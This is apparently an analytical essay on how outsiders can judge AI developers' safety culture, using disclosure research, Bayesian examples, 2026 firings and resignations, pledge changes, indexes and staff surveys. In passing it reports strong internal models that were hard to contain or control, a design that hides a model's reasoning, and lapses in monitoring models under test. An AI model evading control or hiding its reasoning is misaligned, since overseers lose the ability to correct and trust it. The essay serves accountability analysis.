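| Patten (2002) | 131 in the United States | Those with worse environmental records |
| Al-Tuwaijri and colleagues (2004) | 198 large American companies | Those with better records |
| Clarkson and colleagues | 191 in the five most polluting US industries | Those with better records |
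| Dawkins and Fraas (2011) | 363 in the United States | The best and the worst, compared with the average |
| Meng and colleagues (2014) | 533 listed in China | The best and the worst, compared with the average |

In a meta-analysis, Cho and colleagues averaged the results of the 16 studies for which they had enough data, giving larger samples more weight. Across 2,672 companies, they found no association between disclosure and performance, with an average correlation of about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The average stayed near zero as they added later studies, even though environmental regulation and reporting guidelines had become stronger.

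Larger meta-analyses disagree on whether companies with better environmental performance disclose more. *The relationship between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (Doan and Sassen, 2020) covered 62 studies with 56,387 observations and found a weak negative association, meaning that worse performers disclosed slightly more. *A meta-analytical study of cultural conditions moderating the relationship between environmental performance and disclosure* (Ali, Wilson and Saeed, 2024) covered 43 studies and found a significant positive association. Ali, Wilson and Saeed caution that most of these studies did not account for the possibility that disclosure and performance influence each other.

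Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. Doan and Sassen found that results depend on how researchers measure disclosure and performance, although Cho and colleagues had found no such effect in their smaller set. If the cleanest companies disclose to show their success and the dirtiest disclose to defend themselves, both will disclose more than the companies in between. Correlations measure straight-line relationships, so their average can be near zero even when this U-shaped pattern exists.

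The kind of information a company discloses may reveal more than the amount. *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* (Kim and Cheng, 2024) found that, among companies listed on the two main American stock exchanges, poor performers disclosed more financially unimportant information than good performers and less that was important. According to *Greenest Companies Disclose the Most, Says New Study from UofT's Rotman School*, a press release on the work of Clarkson and colleagues, companies shamed into disclosure by bad publicity tend to offer more "soft" information that is hard to verify. Sophisticated reporting does not guarantee good performance. *Measuring corporate environmental performance* (2010) found that companies with the most advanced reporting and environmental management tended to release more toxic substances and comply less with environmental rules.

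Outside scrutiny seems to limit selective disclosure. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Work in Progress, 2016) summarises an international study of companies that report their harmless environmental indicators and omit the serious ones. Heavy polluters had the most to gain from this, but regulators and campaigners also watched them more closely, and that scrutiny had the stronger effect. This is more encouraging than Kim and Cheng's result, though both could be right if poor performers disclose selectively where they expect nobody to notice.

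These findings apply only loosely to AI developers. Researchers can't yet make the same comparison because they have no measure of safety culture equivalent to data on toxic releases, and there are too few frontier developers for averages to mean much. Still, the pollution studies give outsiders good reason not to treat a long framework, or a high score for its contents, as a sign of what happens inside the company.

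### A worked example with invented numbers

The likelihood ratio measures how much a disclosure should change an outsider's mind. It is the probability that a developer with a good safety culture would publish the disclosure, divided by the probability that a developer with a poor one would. In an example with invented numbers, 300 of 1,000 developers have a good safety culture and 700 have a poor one. An outsider who knows nothing else about one of these developers should start by assuming a 30% chance that its culture is good.

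Suppose 300 of 1,000 companies are good, and 90% of the good companies and 60% of the poor ones publish a general policy on raising concerns. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5. Of the 690 companies with a policy, 270 are good, so learning that a company has one raises an outsider's belief that it is good only from 30% to 39%.

Far fewer companies publish statistics on substantiated reports, which are staff concerns confirmed by an investigation. Suppose 40% of good companies publish them, but only 5% of poor ones do, because their statistics would be more embarrassing. The ratio is then 8. Starting again from 30%, the outsider's belief that the company is good rises to 77% if it publishes the statistics and falls to 21% if it does not.

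| What the outsider sees | Good companies | Poor companies | Belief that the culture is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general policy | 270 | 420 | 39% |
| No general policy | 30 | 280 | 10% |
| Statistics on substantiated reports | 120 | 35 | 77% |
| No such statistics | 180 | 665 | 21% |
| A general policy that the law requires of everyone | 300 | 700 | 30% |

With these numbers, a missing policy is stronger evidence about a company's safety practices than a published one. Most companies with good practices have a policy, and so do most with poor practices, but the few companies without one mostly have poor practices.

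An outsider who sees both the policy and the statistics can multiply 1.5 by 8 only if, among good companies and among poor ones, publishing one doesn't change the chance of publishing the other. More realistically, every company that publishes statistics also publishes its policy. The policy then adds nothing once the statistics are out, and the outsider's belief that the company is good stays at 77%. The same caution applies to a developer whose framework, roadmap, code of conduct and web page all make the same general promise.

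The result also depends heavily on the assumption that only 5% of poor companies would publish the statistics. A poor company might be willing to publish a low number of confirmed reports because its staff are too frightened to report anything. If 20% of poor companies published the statistics, the ratio would fall to 2 and belief would rise only to 46%. A company could make its figures more convincing by adding the number of retaliation complaints and the results of an anonymous staff survey, since these may show whether staff are frightened.

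Suppose a law requires every company to publish a general policy, and all of them obey. Good and poor companies are then equally likely to have one, so the ratio is 1 and belief stays at 30%. Outsiders can still learn from the policy's content. A company that sets deadlines and allows appeals when the law requires neither has done something a poor company might avoid. A proven breach of the policy is also informative if poor companies breach theirs more often.

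California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, so publishing one no longer counts in a company's favour. However, the law's penalties make any precise promises in the framework more credible.

### Four tests of a disclosure

An outsider seldom has the percentages for such a calculation. Four questions can help to judge whether a poor company would be reluctant to publish the same thing:

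1. **Is it specific?** Good and poor companies can both truthfully publish a statement that fits almost any conduct. A number, a deadline or a named decision-maker rules some conduct out.
2. **Can anyone check it?** Milgrom's buyer can rely on the salesman's facts because the salesman can't misreport them. Developers can, so a disclosure is more reliable if staff, auditors, regulators or other companies are able to contradict it.
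3. **Is it costly if false?** This follows from Spence's condition. The cost might be a legal penalty, a lawsuit by investors or the distrust of staff who know the truth. A statement too vague to disprove will rarely cost anything.
4. **Does it include bad news?** A company concerned only with its reputation would publish its most favourable facts. An unfavourable fact that outsiders would not have found is therefore better evidence of openness, as long as it matters. A company can also admit to a trivial delay in order to look candid.

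The table applies these tests to statements from three developers.

| Statement | Specific? | Can anyone check it? | Costly if false? | Bad news? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April 2026: responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" | No | Staff could, roughly | Hardly | No |
| OpenAI, January 2026: it aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days | Yes | The person who reports can | Slightly | No |
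| Anthropic, July 2026: it traced three real-world security incidents to six of 141,006 test runs | Yes | An investigator with the records can | Yes | Yes |

Google DeepMind's statement that it has allocated responsibility at every level may well be true, but a company could write it by paraphrasing the EU Code, without looking at its own organisation. A company could make the same claim even if two executives each believed that the other could stop a release.

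OpenAI's statement is more useful, particularly to staff, who can check whether the reply to their report came on time. Outsiders can't check this unless a member of staff tells them. The word "aims" also makes a missed deadline easier to excuse. The statement would do better on all four tests if OpenAI published the share of reports it acknowledged on time, a figure that might reflect badly on the company.

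Anthropic's statement passes all four tests, but the incident count was too low because the search had missed a fourth incident. Passing the tests makes a disclosure stronger evidence, but doesn't establish that it is complete or true.

One statement from each company isn't enough to rank them, because the ranking would depend on which statements were chosen. Anthropic's promise to "strive to avoid" lowering its safety goals, for example, would rank much lower than its incident count, because an outsider can hardly prove that a company did not strive.

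### Promises that staff can use

Sorting disclosures into real practice and reputation management can be misleading, because one document may be both. A company might publish a policy only to please customers and then find that its staff expect it to follow the policy. An engineer who learns that colleagues ran half of a promised safety test is in a stronger position if the promise is public, because the engineer can point to it instead of having to persuade a manager that the full test is worth a delay.

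Meyer and Rowan described formal structure as "myth and ceremony", but they thought such commitments could affect the work. In their account, staff who support an organisation's public face also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage", and the resulting confidence is "in no way fraudulent". They expected staff to do much of this informally, however, and to avoid public embarrassment. The engineer might quietly run the missing half of the test that weekend. The model would be safer, but the official record might still not show that anyone had skipped part of the test, and the launch schedule that caused the problem would not change.

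The pollution research offers little evidence that disclosure reliably improves conduct. If it did, companies that disclosed more should perform better on average, at least after a few years, but Cho and colleagues found no such association. They also cite researchers who worry that companies disclose instead of improving. However, most of this research compares companies with one another, so it can't rule out that a particular company, especially one that started with a poor record, improved after making a public promise.

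A company's motive for publishing matters less than whether staff can hold the company to what it published. If a framework promises a named test before every release and states who may waive it, an engineer who sees only half the test run can ask whether that person waived the rest. But a manager can defend running half the test if the framework promises only "appropriate" testing.

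## Did the companies' conduct match what they had published?

In the second half of 2026, current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly challenged how the companies handled risk. Both companies had already published policies on staff concerns and on dangerous models, so outsiders can compare what the companies did with those policies.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

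In January 2026 OpenAI announced that its Raising Concerns Policy protects employees' rights to raise issues, "including about AI safety". The policy describes open communication and constructive debate as essential to the company's culture. On 12 September Sam Altman also publicly committed to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety.

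Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

The dismissals followed a leak inquiry. On 1 September the news site The Information had published an article about OpenAI's model Astra, whose design reportedly improves performance but makes the model's reasoning less visible to people. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), summarising reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, says that OpenAI's security team afterwards called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team reportedly found disappearing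 messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, which had reviewed OpenAI's report on accidentally graded reasoning.

OpenAI publicly explained the firings only in general terms. It said an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. The company did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the three had broken or how it protects staff who raise safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

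The researchers replied on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of the leak or dealing with outside parties beyond what their jobs required. The table combines the letter with what each of them wrote or said separately.

| Researcher | Reason for the dismissal, in the researcher's account | The researcher's defence |
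|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI told him verbally and not in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation |
| Wang | Access to an executive's email | OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she reported opening a sensitive email within minutes |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details and understood that senior leaders supported the work |

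### What the two accounts leave open

Wang's case makes it harder to argue that OpenAI fired all three for talking to METR, since the reason she reports has nothing to do with evaluators. The reasons Korbak and Balesni report do concern outside safety organisations. Neither man denies that some ways of sharing information would break the rules, but both deny having shared it in those ways.

The use of disappearing messages doesn't show whether the researchers leaked information either, since people use them routinely for privacy as well as to hide leaks. The deleted messages might have shown what the researchers shared, so their absence makes it harder for OpenAI to prove a breach and for the researchers to disprove one.

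Both sides may be describing the same conduct. OpenAI refers to "clear policies", while the researchers write that internal policies "were being developed in real time" because the investigation had no precedent. If the rules were clear, OpenAI could publish the ones it applied without revealing what anyone had shared. It has better reasons to withhold the details of each case, such as the privacy of those involved and a possible lawsuit. In April 2024 OpenAI had fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Free Press Journal treats the two episodes as part of a recurring tension between safety advocacy and control over technical information.

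OpenAI's written promise also covers less than its announcement suggests. Neither the promise nor SB 53 clearly protects disclosures to private evaluators such as METR, so OpenAI could dismiss someone for giving an evaluator confidential information without clearly breaching its policy or that law. If it used that disclosure as a pretext to punish someone for raising a concern internally, it would break its promise not to retaliate. The published evidence isn't enough to tell which happened.

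The dismissals may make remaining staff more cautious, whichever account is right. Suppose the engineer whose team ran only half of a safety test wants to ask a contact at METR whether half is enough. The engineer now knows that OpenAI reportedly asked three colleagues to unlock their personal phones, but not which rule they broke. Korbak et al. write that their former colleagues have become afraid to speak, but people whom a company has just fired are not neutral witnesses to how its remaining staff feel. An anonymous staff survey taken before and after the dismissals would be better evidence.

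The researchers asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations and to honour its commitment to bring in outside auditors. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to TechCrunch, a research leader agreed with their recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Clear written rules would be an easy way to support that statement.

Members of Congress had questioned OpenAI's openness with investigators before the dismissals. A letter of 9 September from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited new reporting and research suggesting that the company may have limited the independent audit of the Hugging Face attack. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin,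 2026) reports that they also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

### The warning before the Hugging Face attack

The House Democrats' letter also cites a *New York Times* account that, months before the attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This exchange received less attention than the dismissals but reveals more about safety culture.

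If the account is accurate, executives put the schedule ahead of safety, which the American nuclear regulator's definition of safety culture is meant to prevent. Employees could raise concerns, which is half of a speak-up culture, but the executives did not act on them. OpenAI's review process for safety concerns might not have helped the employees, since the people responsible had already heard the warning and decided to go ahead.

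According to the lawmakers, OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar didn't mention the warnings. In its report on the attack, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, which is a much weaker admission than saying that staff had warned of the gap.

At the end of October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the records, its new monitoring flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This supports the two employees' view that better monitoring was possible. But a replay is an easier test than a live one, because the people who built the monitors already knew what kind of attack to look for.

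The same letter contains evidence in OpenAI's favour. According to the lawmakers, the company had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. They asked it to maintain the pause until independent oversight was in place. OpenAI, which had earlier hurried its tests to ship on time, was now apparently accepting a delay, though only after an attack had become public.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

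Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote on X, "I resigned from Anthropic today. Neither company is acting responsibly." He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and of gambling with people's lives. The post had 104 million views by the next day, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026).

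In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was in force at the time, Anthropic acknowledges that safety work may conflict with commercial priorities and require sacrifices. Coxon accuses the company of not making enough of these sacrifices. He was in a good position to see how fast both companies were developing models. But in the opening of his post, he doesn't identify a test that Anthropic skipped or a rule it broke, so outsiders can't check his accusation against the policy.

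Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He personally estimated the risk of human extinction within a decade at above 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk (Center for AI Safety newsletter, *AISN #81*).

Hubinger's reply makes Coxon's concern more credible, because Hubinger still worked at Anthropic in a senior safety role and had little to gain by publicly sharing the concern. It also suggests that at least some Anthropic staff can criticise the company's preparations in public. A junior engineer might feel less safe doing so, since the head of a research area is harder to replace and better known outside the company.

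### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned from the company. He called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary, according to an October article in Digital Market Reports.

Robinson's criticism is more relevant to outsiders than most because Robinson was in charge of writing safety reports. Someone in that job would know what the teams had tested, what they had left unfinished and what the company had chosen to leave out. Robinson's departure is therefore a reason to ask how much OpenAI's system cards omit.

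Robinson's criticism doesn't establish whether OpenAI's conduct matched what it had published. "Broken" could refer to pressure to remove unfavourable results, poor cooperation between teams, or a disagreement about strategy that never affected a report. OpenAI's reply is equally hard to test because it doesn't mention any delayed release or changed control. Robinson could make the criticism much stronger by identifying a test result that a published card misrepresented, but OpenAI's usual staff confidentiality terms may forbid this.

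### Staff fears about unreleased models

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. According to Axios, these models are far more powerful than the companies' public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders consider the problem fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

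OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that using a model only internally does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

These fears don't show that either company has broken its framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Anthropic's policy both leave the final decision to executives, with some oversight from board members, and neither requires most of the staff to agree. Holding back a model that staff believe is dangerous serves the frameworks' purpose. A company would depart from its framework if it released such a model without the required safeguards, or used it widely inside the company without assessing the risk.

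Internal use deserves the closer attention, as Anthropic conceded in its reply. A model that customers never see can still write the company's code, access its computers and help train the next model. At Anthropic, at least 200 employees are entitled to read each full risk report, so they can check whether the next one describes the control problems that Axios reported.

The main weakness of the Axios report as evidence is that "many" is vague. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, so a reporter could describe 50 worried researchers as "many" even though they would be less than 1% of the staff. But those 50 might be the people who test the strongest models, in which case their view should count for more than that of thousands of colleagues who have never used those models.

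### Anthropic makes its pause conditional

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and so to pause if its safeguards fell behind, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 removed that commitment and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

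Anthropic published its reasons with the change. It mainly argued that if one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, the less careful ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The change can also be defended as more honest, because if executives already know that they would not stop alone, a policy that promises otherwise misleads everyone who relies on it, including staff.

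The argument gets weaker as more companies adopt it. Suppose three developers each promise to pause a dangerous model if the other two do. Each can truthfully say it is willing to stop, yet all three continue because none will go first. Much of the value of an unconditional pledge was that it could break this deadlock. The pledge was also meant for times when stopping would put a company at a competitive disadvantage, so a company that withdraws it because of competition does so when it is most likely to be needed.

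Anthropic replaced its old pledge openly rather than breaking it. But people who had joined the company or trusted it because of the pledge had reason to expect it to last. Before the change in February, an engineer who thought a model's safeguards were inadequate could cite a rule that required the company to stop. Now the engineer has to persuade executives that stopping is worthwhile even if competitors continue.

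The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index found that several developers had weakened pledges of this kind, and xAI and Google DeepMind had already replaced firm wording elsewhere in their frameworks with "may". This wider pattern is consistent with Anthropic's explanation that competition makes such promises hard for any company to keep, though it does not rule out a change in Anthropic's values.

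### Anthropic delays its next model

Nine months later, Anthropic did more than its revised policy clearly required. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes models more capable. This delay addresses the gap in internal use by giving testers time before colleagues start to depend on the model for that research.

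A delay is harder for a careless company to imitate than a statement of values, because the company loses time while rivals continue. Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, and its filing had described falling behind competitors as a danger. The announcement is also specific enough for employees to contradict, since hundreds of people might know if large-scale pretraining began in December.

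The training delay may still have little effect on the world. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of delay. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime and other developers haven't stopped.

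A six-week delay can be a real sacrifice for Anthropic, and therefore evidence about its priorities, even if it barely changes when dangerous models arrive. The delay could also make this particular model much safer if the company uses it to fix a known weakness, an effect the median forecast doesn't measure. Outsiders can judge this better once Anthropic publishes what it changed during the delay.

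The delay doesn't restore the promise that Anthropic removed in February, and employees can't cite the delay as a rule. Anthropic's leaders chose to wait this time and can choose differently next time, when a competitor may be closer or investors less patient.

### Did signing the July letter lead to reprisals?

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Korbak and colleagues count 394 signatories from OpenAI, which would be about a third of the total.

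No published account of OpenAI's dismissals attributes them to the letter, but there are links between the two. According to the researchers' own letter, Wang coined the term "pacing", which the petition made popular. CNBC reported that all three had posted on X in September, calling for companies to pace the frontier or highlighting safety concerns. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

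The number of signatories is evidence against a general campaign of reprisals for supporting pacing. Even if all three had signed, they would be less than 1% of OpenAI's signatories, and the company left hundreds of other supporters in place. It could still have singled out the three most active supporters.

Public reports would also miss most milder retaliation. A signatory who received a poor review in November, or whose colleagues stopped inviting them to planning meetings, might not know why and would have little to show a journalist. OpenAI could compare the ratings and promotions of signatories with those of similar colleagues, but no outsider has the records to do so.

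Supporting the letter may not have been very risky. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's December article *AI leaders beg*. Employees who ask the government to pace the whole industry are asking for something their own chief executives have come to support. A letter from 394 employees objecting to the release of a particular OpenAI model would test the company's tolerance of dissent much more.

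### How to read departures

Employees who resign can tell outsiders about a company they know and no longer depend on for a salary. Their accounts are most useful when they report facts that others can check. For example, Korbak said that he was METR's contact and that OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, and OpenAI could contradict him. Coxon's statement that two companies are gambling with people's lives is a judgement, so readers can weigh it only by how much they trust his expertise and motives.

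Counting departures is much less useful. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* cites Business Insider's count of twelve executives who left OpenAI in 2026. It describes prominent departures, including those of Brad Lightcap, who left after eight years to start something new, and Fidji Simo, who moved to a part-time advisory role after a diagnosis of chronic illness. Counting these two as safety resignations would make the company look worse for reasons unrelated to safety.

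The team's break-up is more relevant but also ambiguous. Moving risk specialists into other teams can bring them closer to the people who build models, or it can leave nobody with the time and authority to assess the whole risk. Outsiders would need to know who took over the assessments and whether that person can still delay a release.

Outsiders who don't know the base rate, meaning how many people would leave in an ordinary year, can get a comparison between companies backwards. Suppose one developer has 300 safety staff, of whom 10% leave in a year, and one in ten of those who leave criticises it publicly. Another has 60 safety staff, of whom 40% leave, and all of them keep quiet because they fear losing money or future jobs. Outsiders would see three critical resignations at the first company and none at the second, even though staff leave the second at four times the rate.

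Rules about speech also affect how the count changes over time. Some of the increase in public criticism since OpenAI dropped its restrictive exit terms in 2024 may come from people being freer to speak rather than from the company getting worse.

The views of employees who stay are harder to learn. Some disagree with those who leave, and others share their concerns but think they can do more good from inside. Others may be waiting for shares to vest or may need their employer to keep a work visa. The 394 signatories at OpenAI and Hubinger at Anthropic show that people can stay without agreeing with how the industry is developing AI. Most employees have said nothing publicly, which is consistent with any of these reasons for staying.

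An open dispute can even be a good sign, since outsiders might hear of very few disagreements at a company that punishes staff for raising problems. When the head of alignment science publicly agrees with a colleague who has just resigned, the company has a serious problem to solve, but its staff can at least describe it. The open letter by three researchers is weaker evidence that staff can criticize their company freely, because they wrote it only after losing their jobs. It would have been stronger evidence if they had published the same criticism while still employed and kept their jobs.

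## How can an outsider assess a developer's safety culture?

Journalists and departing staff reveal only the parts of a developer's safety culture that someone chose to make public. Experts can assess it more systematically by grading the company, researchers by surveying its staff, and auditors by examining its records. Each method has blind spots that a company can exploit to look good.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | How a company could game it |
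|---|---|---|---|
| Expert index | Published commitments, known disputes and differences between companies | Daily habits, and anything nobody has published | Write policies to match the scoring criteria |
| Staff survey | Whether staff feel able to raise concerns | People who don't answer or have already left | Choose easy questions, leave out contractors or publish only the good results |
| Third-party audit | Whether records and interviews support the company's claims | Anything outside the agreed scope | Pick a lenient auditor or narrow the scope |
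| Press reports and former staff | Particular events the company did not disclose | Ordinary days, and companies whose staff are afraid to talk | Discourage leaks and enforce contracts |

### How the AI Safety Index produces its grades

For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute compared nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, from tests for dangerous capabilities to public messaging. It collected documents and press reports up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it.

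Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades, with each expert grading the domains closest to their own expertise. The indicators have no fixed weights, so one reviewer may give the most weight to a company's legal structure and another to how it treated a whistleblower. The Institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C was unanimous or the average of a B, a C and a D.

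The domain closest to safety culture is governance and accountability. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F. On the Institute's scale, a B means defined roles and accountability with minor gaps, and an F means no credible accountability framework.

This grade combines four indicators: the company's legal structure, how much of its whistleblowing policy is public, the quality of that policy (the 29-item scores), and its "reporting culture and whistleblowing track record". Only the last directly concerns what happens when staff speak up. If reviewers weighted the four equally, it would make up about 4% of a company's overall grade, so a company could do well overall even if its staff were afraid to speak up.

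The evidence on reporting culture is also hard to grade. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, citing sexual discrimination as the reason. The entry for Google includes a British sales employee's allegation of retaliation, but a judge dismissed her claims. Each reviewer has to decide how much a disputed or failed claim should count.

Companies with no known cases of retaliation are also hard to grade. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. Alibaba Cloud scored slightly higher than Z.ai, even though reviewers cited retaliation at Alibaba against an employee who had reported a sexual assault. The difference is probably due to Alibaba's published code of ethics, since Z.ai has no public policy.

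The Institute also counts having few public leaks as good practice, reasoning that a healthy company settles problems internally. But a company whose staff fear dismissal will also have few leaks.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its focus on observable practices "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". It can't verify what individual companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also has trouble distinguishing a company with poor practices from one that discloses little.

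Anthropic's B therefore shows only that, in early June 2026, its published rules and known record looked better than those of the other eight companies. The grade predates Anthropic's disclosure that its biological-weapons filters had been off on contractor platforms, and OpenAI's C predates the attack on Hugging Face and the dismissal of the three safety researchers. Small differences between grades mean little. For example, the report grades OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 as C in a table and C+ in the text.

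### What safety-climate surveys measure

A survey can cover the ordinary working days that an index misses. According to Griffin and Curcuruto, Zohar defined safety climate in 1980 as perceptions that workers share, so researchers ask people more about their workplace than about themselves. Hospital staff, for example, rate on a five-point scale how much they agree that it is difficult to speak up about a problem with patient care. Researchers then average the answers for a ward or site and check that colleagues broadly agree, because an average of very high and very low scores would not describe a shared climate.

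*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) examined 29 safety questionnaires, which had between 3 and 69 questions each. Some questionnaires also cover how dangerous the job is, which is weak evidence about the employer because jobs such as firefighting are risky even under the most careful managers.

He et al. (2019), in *How it safety climate formed*, call safety climate a "robust predictor of safety outcomes", citing several meta-analyses, but the effect is modest. Beus and colleagues pooled 11 samples in which researchers measured the climate of a group or organisation before counting injuries. They found a correlation of −0.24, meaning that a better climate tended to be followed by fewer injuries. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke found a correlation of −0.33, but did not separate group averages from individual answers.

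A correlation of −0.24 means that climate accounts for about 6% of the variation in injuries. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 58 of every 100 workplaces with a below-average climate would go on to have more injuries than average, compared with 42 of every 100 with an above-average climate. This difference would be much more useful to an insurer that covers thousands of workplaces than to someone trying to judge a single company.

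Beus and colleagues report several other results that matter for anyone reading a survey from an AI developer:

- The correlation varied so much between settings that its plausible range ran from −0.65 to 0.18. In some workplaces, climate may not predict injuries at all.
- Past injuries predicted climate slightly better (−0.29) than climate predicted later injuries. A bad score may therefore be the result of an accident, and a survey at OpenAI just after the Hugging Face attack might have found a worse climate than one a month earlier.
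- Predictions got weaker as the period over which researchers counted injuries got longer. A survey from last year may say little about a developer that has since doubled its staff.
- The best single predictor was whether staff thought management was committed to safety. If a developer could publish the answer to only one question, this would be a good choice.

Injury records are incomplete. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline. Workplaces with a poor safety climate probably leave more of these unreported, which would make safety climate surveys look less predictive than they are.

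All these studies counted harm to workers, such as falls and cuts. Nobody knows if the same questions would predict whether an AI developer will miss a dangerous ability in a model. The link is plausible, since in both cases someone has to notice a problem and feel able to report it, but we can't assume the figure of −0.24 applies to AI developers.

### What 80% agreement can hide

The Future of Life Institute considers it a good result if a company has at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of staff agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear", and has had no credible retaliation cases in the previous 24 months. The Institute lists no such survey for any of the nine companies. Stelling and colleagues found a staff survey in only one safety framework, xAI's, and that survey collects forecasts about AI.

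Suppose a developer with 1,000 staff runs the survey, and 320 of the 400 people who answer agree with the statement. The company can truthfully announce that 80% of respondents feel free to raise concerns, well above the benchmark.

The true share could be anywhere from 32% (320 out of 1,000), if none of the other 600 people would have agreed, to 92% (920 out of 1,000), if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely, but the company meets the benchmark only if at least 380 of the 600 would have agreed. If half of them would have, the true share is 62%.

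The usual margin of error doesn't account for this problem. It would be about three percentage points for 400 people picked at random from 1,000, but these 400 chose to respond. Frightened staff may distrust the promise of anonymity and ignore the survey, or angry staff may be especially likely to answer it. If 80% of respondents agree, the company would need a response rate of 87.5% to be sure of reaching the benchmark even if everyone else disagreed.

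A staff survey can mislead even if everyone responds. Suppose a company asks its 1,000 employees whether they feel safe raising concerns. If all 50 members of the safety team say no and 90% of the other 950 employees say yes, the company will report 86% agreement, even though the people most likely to discover a danger are afraid to mention it. Separate results for the safety team would reveal this, but in very small teams they could also reveal who said what.

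The score can also rise because unhappy people leave. If 700 of 1,000 staff agree, and 100 of the 300 who disagree resign without being replaced, agreement rises from 70% to 78% even though nothing has improved for anyone who stayed.

A useful published survey would give the exact wording of its questions, the number of people invited, the response rate and the results for safety staff. It would also ask about specific events, because loyalty to the employer is less likely to influence answers to "The last time you raised a concern, what happened?" than answers to "Do you feel free to raise concerns?"

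### Surveys of AI company staff

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a survey of people who work on AI. Of the respondents, 82% said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity.

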